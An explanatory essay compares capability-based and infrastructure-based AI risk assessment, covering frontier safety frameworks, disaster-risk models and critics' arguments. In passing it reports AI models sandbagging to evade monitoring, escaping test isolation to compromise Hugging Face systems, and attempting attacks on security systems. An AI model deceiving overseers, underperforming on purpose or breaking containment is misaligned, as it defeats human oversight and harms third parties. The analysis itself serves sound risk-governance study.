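# Whether AI Risk Should Be Assessed by Model Capability or by the Surrounding Infrastructure

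## Two ways of measuring AI risk

AI risk assessment means estimating how much harm an AI system could do, and how likely that harm is, so that developers and governments can decide what precautions to require. Most assessments start with the model. Developers and government institutes test it on hard tasks in areas such as hacking or biology, and stronger results lead to stricter safeguards. Critics argue that the harm a given ability does depends mainly on the platforms that carry the model's outputs, the machines it can reach and the defences against it, so assessments should be based on these. Others want assessors to consider both the model and its surroundings. The choice determines whether a model counts as dangerous everywhere or only in some places, and whether its developer alone pays for precautions or platforms, banks and hospitals do too.

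Suppose a program forges photographs of celebrities endorsing a bogus investment. Its owner could post the pictures on a personal website with ten visitors, or on a large social network whose ranking software shows each convincing one to a hundred thousand people. A test of the program alone would give the same score in both cases, but the losses could differ ten-thousandfold. However, if the program could not produce a convincing face, neither audience would lose money to it.

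### Capability and infrastructure

*Capability* means what a model can do, given stated tools, time and help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions are part of the definition because a model with a code editor and a week to work can do things that the same model cannot do in a single reply. The forger's editing tools therefore count towards its capability, but its audience does not.

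*Infrastructure* has a narrow and a broad sense, and it is easy to slip from one to the other when arguing about AI risk. In the narrow sense, it means the channels, platforms and connections through which a model's outputs reach people and machines, such as a social network's ranking software, a messaging app's forward button, or the link between an AI agent and a company's payment system. The broad sense also includes the defences and institutions that deal with those outputs, such as fraud teams, software patching, vaccine stocks and courts. The claim that infrastructure matters more than capability is much easier to defend in the broad sense, because nearly everything outside the model then counts as infrastructure. But evidence that a platform's design multiplied the audience for a rumour supports only the narrow claim, since it doesn't show how much institutions such as hospitals affect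 risk.

*Resilience*, a society's ability to absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, falls only under the broad sense. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure it that distinguishes between the background conditions that make a society susceptible to harm, its short-term ability to respond and recover (coping capacity), and its longer-term ability to plan and adjust (adaptive capacity).

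*Indexing* risk to a variable means that the assessed risk, and the duties that follow from it, rise and fall with that variable. Current practice mostly indexes risk to model capability. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in *frontier safety frameworks*, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

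### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers face a similar problem with storms and earthquakes, and they do not measure risk by the strength of the storm alone. The United Nations has an office for disaster risk reduction, UNDRR, and the official definition in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) makes potential losses a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. *Hazard* is the source of possible harm, *exposure* is the people or systems it can reach, and *vulnerability* is how badly they suffer when it reaches them. (Capacity, in this field, means a society's strength in managing disasters and has nothing to do with what a model can do.)

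Two typhoons of 2013 show why the parts of risk need to be assessed separately. Both reached Category 5, the top of the scale. Lekima, with winds of around 240 kilometres per hour, had no impact on people or assets. Haiyan, a few weeks later, affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. *Exposure*, on UNDRR's PreventionWeb site, attributes the difference to what lay in each storm's path. The comparison is imperfect because Haiyan's winds were about a third faster, peaking at 315 kilometres per hour, but that alone does not explain so large a difference in harm.

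Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the scheme to AI with the equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, and warned that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". In their example, the owners of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). An extended version divides the product by the ability to cope. If people lost control of a very powerful system and had no way to recover, that divisor would be zero and the risk would have no upper limit. Anyone who takes this case seriously has little reason to refine estimates of exposure, which partly explains why researchers worried about extinction so often start from capability.

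For more ordinary systems, the main source of risk varies from case to case. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) gives the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see online. A single bad recommendation does little damage, but these systems influence almost every user of the largest platforms, so the risk comes mainly from exposure. Social robots for elderly people or autistic children have few users, and the concern is how vulnerable those users are. The paper's most telling example is ChatGPT. Technically, it was an existing model that OpenAI had tuned for conversation. The change in November 2022 was that anyone could use it for free, and a million people did within five days.

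Capability falls mostly under hazard, and narrow infrastructure mostly under exposure, but the match is imperfect. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the scheme from climate research to software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The hazards it lists are opacity and poor or misused training data. In that case the hazard grows as the system gets worse at its job, so a capability test would rank the systems' risk in the wrong order. The meaning of "vulnerability" also varies. Hendrycks and Mazeika count research that hardens a model against attackers as reducing vulnerability, so the vulnerable party is the model, whereas Zanotti and colleagues apply the term to children and old people.

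### Harm as a product

For deliberate misuse, four countable quantities can replace the loose scheme:

harm = attempts × success rate × reach × damage per person reached

Attempts are how often someone tries in a given period. The success rate is the share of attempts that work, and it is the factor that capability affects most directly. Reach is how many people or systems a successful output or action gets to. Damage per person reached is an average over everyone who saw the forgery, including the many who ignored it. The product is exact only if each factor is measured given the earlier ones. Reach, for example, must be the average audience of forgeries that passed as genuine, not of all forgeries. The product is a special case of expected harm, which is the sum of every possible loss weighted by its probability. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, start from expected harm and conclude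 that risk is not a property of a model "considered in isolation".

The table applies the formula to the investment forger. Every number in it is invented. The last two columns refer to the network only.

| Factor | Website | Network | Highest plausible value | Monthly cost of halving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 100 | 100 | 300 | $80,000 |
| Success rate | 5% | 5% | 100% | $200,000 |
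| People reached per success | 10 | 100,000 | 500,000 | $120,000 |
| Damage per person reached | $2 | $2 | $4 | $20,000 |
| Harm per month | $100 | $1,000,000 | | |

The formula alone does not determine which factor matters most, because the factors are multiplied together and doubling any one of them doubles the result. Ranking them requires some further fact, and people who argue about "the main driver" of AI harm often have different facts in mind.

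They may mean the factor that varies most between cases. Only reach differs between the website and the network, so reach accounts for the whole ten-thousandfold gap. But the answer depends on which cases someone compares. A year earlier, when the forger succeeded once in a thousand tries, harm on the same network was $20,000 a month. It is now $1,000,000 a month with reach unchanged, so capability accounts for the whole increase. Results in real risk studies also depend on the comparison. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* reports a drought analysis in which hazard was the main driver throughout, but exposure and vulnerability contributed more in countries where risk was rising than in those where it was falling.

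They may instead mean the *bottleneck*, the step that currently limits how much harm occurs. When harm is calculated by multiplying several factors, the bottleneck is the factor furthest below its maximum. On the network, attempts could triple, reach could grow fivefold and damage per person could double, while the success rate could rise twentyfold. A better forger is therefore the largest threat to the network's users, even though capability explained none of the difference between the network and the website.

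Or they may mean the factor that is cheapest to change. Halving any of the four saves $500,000 a month. Making the forgeries easier to spot costs $200,000, slowing the spread of unverified pictures costs $120,000, and having banks hold suspicious payments for a day, which halves the average loss, costs $20,000. On this reading, the banks' handling of payments comes before both the forger and the ranking software.

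So the same table supports three answers: reach, success rate and damage per person. The factors also change together. An easier tool draws in more fraudsters, and ranking software that favours striking pictures gives a better forger a bigger audience. Suppose the success rate doubles to 10% and news of this brings in 50% more attempts. Harm then triples. Whether to attribute the extra harm to capability or to the new fraudsters is an accounting choice, and any percentage breakdown of blame depends on it.

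### Capabilities that start from zero

When harm is calculated by multiplying success rate by reach, gaining a capability has a different effect from improving it. If the forger never succeeds, it does no harm on the website or the network, however many people it reaches. When its success rate rises from zero to 5%, the network's users begin to lose $1,000,000 a month. Going from 5% to 10% doubles the existing loss, and going from 90% to 99% increases it by a tenth.

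Records of past incidents tend to understate the importance of capability. Every recorded incident involved an ability that somebody already had, and cases where the ability was missing produced no incident to record. The records understate the importance of reach for the same reason, since nobody logs forgeries that no one saw. Zanotti and colleagues hold that risk exists only where hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present, which makes each a necessary condition. Comparing only cases that meet a necessary condition is a poor way to judge its importance.

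Whether a capability starts from zero depends on the baseline. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. If a person with ordinary editing software already succeeds 4% of the time, causing losses of $800,000 a month, and a model replaces that person and succeeds 5% of the time, the model adds $200,000 a month. That is a modest increase for the victims, even though the ability is new for the machine. For a weapon that nobody could previously build, there is no existing loss to subtract, so all of the risk is marginal.

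Baselines can also move. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. It warns that absolute risk can climb undetected while each step looks small. For example, if each of ten releases raises the success rate by 10% over its predecessor, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original.

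### Explaining harm, measuring risk and assigning duties

Much of the dispute conflates three questions that need separate answers: what explains past harm, what assessors should measure, and what should trigger duties.

Explaining past outcomes means comparing cases, and the forger example showed how much the result depends on which cases are chosen. Measuring risk depends instead on what someone can observe in time to act on it. Before launch, a developer can test a model's success rate but can only forecast its reach. Zanotti and colleagues see no fully satisfactory solution to this for general-purpose systems, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. They suggest releasing such systems to a limited group first, but concede that some risks may appear only at the scale of a whole society. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as "an imperfect proxy for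 risk" that is nonetheless easier to evaluate than risk itself. This is a good reason to measure capability, but not to measure it alone. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside conditions, such as who the attackers are. A capability score would have been the same for the website's $100 and the network's $1,000,000.

Assigning duties also requires considering who can act, how soon, at what cost, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Exposure to asbestos fibres explains who fell ill, but several countries banned the material itself because they could remove the hazard at its source. Governments cannot stop a volcano from erupting, so they restrict building nearby and plan evacuations.

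The same reasoning can justify different rules for AI models of equal ability. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall them. If the forger's weights are published, a duty that began only once it had a large audience would come too late, even if reach explained all past financial losses. If the forger runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still cut off access when the audience grows, so a trigger tied to reach could work.

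## The case for assessing model capability

Most defenders of capability testing accept that a model's surroundings matter. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, writes that AI's risks "depend heavily" on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The case for assessing capability first is mostly about timing and control. A developer can still withhold a model if tests show it to be dangerous before release, and some harms after release may come too fast, or last too long, for anyone to put right.

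### Why developers start with the model

The logic is clearest in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum ability a model would need to cause that harm. If a model falls below every level, the company accepts the risk of deploying it to an audience of any size, because the model should lack something the harm requires. In the forger's case, this amounts to checking that the success rate is close to zero before asking who will see the pictures. OpenAI used to rely on the same reasoning. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that, until then, the limitations of the company's models had made them safe to deploy in areas such as biology and hacking, even without safeguards.

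A low score is reassuring only if testers drew out everything the model can do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Those tests measured what Astra can do under instruction and provide little evidence about what it is inclined to do. Even so, the results weaken the claim that developers can reliably measure capability before release.

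It is also easier to oversee a few organisations than many. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. Inspectors could plausibly visit all twelve, but not every platform, company and messaging group that might carry a model's outputs. However, these developers can still undercut one another's precautions. Google DeepMind concedes that some of its precautions will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

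Published weights give a further reason to decide before release. They cannot be recalled, and they may let anyone remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. When OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, its testers account for this by retraining the model as an attacker might.

The harm may also be irreversible. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or beyond remedy. Its most serious biological threshold concerns new pathogens that could kill millions and against which society has few defences. Anyone who waited for data on how such a pathogen spread, or how hospitals coped, would be collecting it during the outbreak. Irreversibility is a weaker reason for capability triggers where society has time to adjust. Google DeepMind decides against costlier protection from theft for models skilled at cyberattacks, partly because defenders could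 automate their own work and society could adapt. It reasons similarly about manipulation, where harm builds more slowly.

Some models could do damage without being released. AI developers use their own unreleased models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) warns that a model used this way could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. Internal models have already caused harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that models escaped their isolation during OpenAI's own security tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that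 works by trial and reward.

Internal use is a good counterexample to the claim that harm requires a public platform, but connections still matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the escape, the company cut its riskier workloads off from the internet and removed shared services that a model might exploit. Those are changes to infrastructure in the narrow sense, all within one company.

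### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI's rating of Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. The process starts with a *threat model*, an account of who could cause what harm with a given ability, and how. OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Frontier AI must also provide a plausible way to cause the harm that older tools, such as those of 2021, did not. Finally, tests must be able to track the relevant ability closely.

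OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model with suitable tools is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

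OpenAI begins testing with automated evaluations, for which it sets warning scores in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results. It may decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert attacks and laboratory studies. OpenAI's Astra model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model.

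After a model crosses a capability threshold, staff write a second report. It lists each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. For Astra, they considered both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating.

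The 2025 framework's stricter rule for Critical models required staff to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI mostly slowed Astra's development rather than halting it. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August.

The other two companies vary the procedure. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, it requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Anthropic now publishes its main assessment every three to six months instead of tying it to individual releases. This Risk Report covers all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. Anthropic adds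 a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already covered.

### Where the surroundings already count

None of the three companies considers capability alone. Anthropic heads its table of thresholds "Capability or usage threshold", and one row depends largely on usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. The same model might therefore qualify when it is used to write and review its successor's training code, but not when it is used to draft marketing emails. Anthropic expects the row to apply first inside AI companies and later in governments. Some of the precautions it recommends also concern access, such as dividing up internal systems so that a model has fewer opportunities for sabotage.

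OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds depend on the targets as well as the model. According to OpenAI's plain-language summary, Astra can break into many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Tools count towards capability, but access to a target is infrastructure in the narrow sense, and the target's defences are infrastructure in the broad sense. If software makers fixed flaws faster, a future model of equal skill might fall short of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also calls for different safeguards in different settings, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. The company plans to revise its main framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

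Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons includes a judgement about what most limits their development. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing them, so that a well-funded team would no longer need a world-leading specialist. If obtaining materials became the main barrier instead, the same model would add less risk.

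For automated AI research, companies define thresholds partly by results in their own workplaces. An Anthropic model would cross the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also count, if automation were a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if automation merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, so AI could be doing much of the research without crossing it.

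Thresholds of this kind lose some of the practical advantages of a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should see how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate computing power, none of which outsiders can learn by testing a model.

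Once a model attains a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind also considers how widely it plans to deploy the model, what other public models can already do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. The framework does not require these questions for a model below every critical level. Assessing capability first makes sense when the harm requires that capability. It works less well for harms that a mediocre model can do at great scale, such as those of the forger on the large network. Google leaves harms outside the framework to its other safety policies.

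### The disagreement over persuasion

Capability thresholds are hard to set for persuasion because the effect of a message depends so much on who hears it, how often and from whom. OpenAI's original framework still set them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes the Critical threshold, which required content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests.

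OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. Mowshowitz replies that even if society needs to respond, this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

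Manipulation returned a year later because of legal requirements. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules, and the framework covers "harmful manipulation", such as election interference. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sets capability levels for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It argues that measures such as monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

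OpenAI in effect accepts the infrastructure view for one kind of harm, manipulation. That is reasonable if audiences vary far more than models' persuasive skill does. It is harder to defend if the skill is improving quickly, because monitoring would reveal the improvement only after people had begun to use it on others. Google DeepMind also thinks society can defend itself against manipulation, but it keeps an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

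The three companies' thresholds differ elsewhere too:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Removed in 2025 | Exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model undermining human control | Yes, if it has enough access and people rely on it | Under research | Yes, at a lower tier |

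Anthropic thus has no threshold for the one area in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason for dropping its references to cyber operations. They suggest it may consider cyberattacks unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, the companies disagree at least as much about the world's defences as about what models can do.

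### How much harm follows a crossing

The main weakness of a capability threshold is that crossing it is a poor predictor of how much harm will follow, because the number of attempts and their reach remain unknown. It is also often unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI notes that some tests can rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

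Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

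This ambiguity was one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had hoped that threshold crossings would persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain findings were weak grounds for action. It also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could provide some safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged its strictest standard for protecting weights "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy drops the earlier implied promise to pause when the company cannot keep risks acceptable. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and introduces the Risk Reports, which cover capabilities, threat models and safeguards together.

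Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive under the old policy not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. A platform that had to measure its own reach would have the same incentive, so this problem is not specific to capability. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not follow. They particularly welcome the coverage of internal models. They remain worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about Google DeepMind's reliance on internal judgement.

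OpenAI's process is also vague about how much risk can remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be an adequate standard at any level of capability, and so gives little guidance at a particular one. With Astra, the Critical rating determined which precautions OpenAI worked on, but the release depended on a separate judgement about whether they were good enough. The 91.5% refusal rate is not enough to make that judgement. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence, but the example shows how important it is to notice and block persistent attackers.

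A more capable model is not necessarily more inclined to cause trouble. OpenAI tempted its models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did.

Some of the newest proposals use measures even further removed from harm. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic that he is eager to agree on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss is a general indicator,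 like the computing-power thresholds in some laws, and does not account for the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

Defenders of thresholds can answer that a trigger need not predict harm accurately. It only has to show whether precautions are worth their cost. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $200 billion disaster. (The figures are invented, though a loss of that size would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.) The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of disaster without it is above 1%:

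break-even chance = cost ÷ (loss × share prevented) = 1 ÷ (200 × 0.5) = 1%

If a capability test raises the estimated chance from one in a million to one in ten, the developer should pay for the safeguard, and more precise data on attackers would not change that decision. But if the test leaves the estimate between 0.2% and 5%, the decision depends on facts about the outside world, such as how many people would try and how well defenders would respond.

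## The case for assessing the infrastructure

Critics of capability testing think that facts about the outside world settle most questions of AI risk, not only the close ones. The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that most safety questions cannot be answered without knowing where and how people will use a model. A model that nobody could misuse, they say, would be like a computer that nobody could use for bad things.

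### The missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open a file. Plenty of honest emails do the same. The phishing email is criminal because of the file, which the fraudster has no reason to show to the model that drafts the text. The model therefore gets the same request from a fraudster as from a marketing department, and it can only help both or refuse both. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's outputs. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

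People can misuse a model through requests that look harmless. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add misleading context later. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would mostly ask the same questions as any synthetic biologist, so to guarantee that a model never helped, it would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

An invented example shows how many honest requests can be refused when a model lacks context about its users. Suppose a model receives a million requests for persuasive emails, 1,000 of them from fraudsters. If the requests look identical, refusing them all blocks 999 honest requests for every fraudulent one. Even a filter that catches 90% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly refuses only 1% of the honest ones would block 9,990 honest requests to stop 900 fraudulent ones, or about eleven for each.

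A developer's staff are better placed than the model to detect misuse, because they can look at everything an account has done. Suppose that each request from an account contains a faint clue, 10% more likely to come from a fraudster than from a marketer. One such clue is almost no evidence, but 100 independent ones would multiply the odds by about 13,800 (1.1¹⁰⁰), raising the chance that the account belongs to a fraudster from one in a thousand to about 93%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see more promise in monitoring accounts than in training models to refuse, and would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. But nobody can monitor a person who runs published weights on a private computer, and an attacker can divide the work among several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models that are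 individually safe can still enable misuse together.

The 2024 essay makes some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat copyrighted text that a model has memorised in a similar way. They also support studying the model when people rely on it for legal or medical advice, though they regard that as a separate subject from misuse. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model lacks information about who has consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes, because honest users lose much less than they would if it refused all emails. With this correction, missing context justifies answering a request only where refusing would harm honest users more than it would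 help potential victims.

Their first two recommendations are to put the main defences outside models and to judge a release by its marginal risk. They would keep red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. But because testers already know that people can misuse a model, they think red teams should instead find out how far an attacker with the best available AI could get, and warn defenders early. Finally, they want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds the strongest attack it can may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something dangerous. OpenAI did later publish Astra's successful attacks, along with its Critical rating.

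Measuring how much of a cyberattack a model can automate is itself a capability test. The phishing argument is about whether refusals work and where defences should go, and it could be right even if capability predicted risk very well.

### From refusals to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument part of a general account of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because developers must turn new methods into products and organisations must then reorganise around them. They think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment.

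They also address the objection to the phishing argument that a developer could give the model more context, such as a user's personal data, so that it could judge the user's intent. They answer that this would break the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs, and would give thieves something new to steal. They still credit alignment, the training that makes a model behave as intended, with making outputs less harmful and less biased and with slowing down casual attackers.

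Narayanan and Kapoor propose measuring the balance between attack and defence in each field instead of attackers' abilities alone. A model that finds software flaws helps both the criminal who exploits them and the company that fixes them, and its score on a hacking test does not measure who gains more.

They therefore prefer resilience to *nonproliferation*, their term for export controls, licences and other limits on who can have powerful AI. Such limits are a single barrier, and a society that relies on them has little other protection if thieves steal a model's weights or training becomes much cheaper. Instead, they would work on early-warning systems, incident reporting and better tools for defenders. They think the same defences would help against a model that pursued goals nobody intended, a danger they call speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero.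 The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models happened before release, which is some evidence against the claim that risk comes mainly from deployment. However, stronger defences around the models and at Hugging Face could have contained the break-in.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to cyberattacks in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Slow adoption supports their economic forecast, but they make clear that it does not protect against cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for any organisation to change. Their case depends on whether defenders can keep up. As a precedent, they cite the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download one, yet they became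 a standard tool of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

The transition may still be rough. In the internet's early years, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies most exposed. They write that restricting access to advanced models "might be helpful in the short run", but is not a complete solution because open-weight models are only months behind. They object much less to voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

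The comparison with fuzzers covers only part of what newer models can do. A fuzzer finds faults but leaves a person to exploit or fix them. Astra, released about four months after the essay, also turned faults into working attacks. Defenders benefit from faster discovery if someone can write and install a fix. A hospital without security staff may benefit very little, and Narayanan and Kapoor want investment in defences for such places.

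Their most recent position is more inclusive than the title of the 2024 essay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, STABL, and endorsed "a broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is one part and resilience becomes central. Earlier, in July, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct until some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. That is a large exception, because defences take time to build. If models' abilities jumped within weeks, a capability test might be the only warning early enough to use.

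### Judging a system where people use it

Safety engineers reached a similar view decades before chatbots. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, illustrate it with a humanoid robot that has the same capabilities in a care home and a factory but needs different safeguards in each. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. McDermid and colleagues call the engineers' approach "downstream" safety and the developers' capability tests "upstream". They point out that a model able to acquire computing power and run extra copies of itself might use that power to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer, so nobody can assess the benefit or risk without knowing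 the application.

Testing a tool outside the setting where it will be used can miss errors. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that Epic, a health software company, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. The error came to light in hospitals, but it was in the program itself, and a better capability test would have left that input out.

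*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that keeping a model within limits its developer wrote should be called security rather than safety, because the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Enforcing those limits may reduce risk, for example by denying the model dangerous tools, but it cannot show that the combined risk from the model, its users and the firms that deploy it is tolerable.

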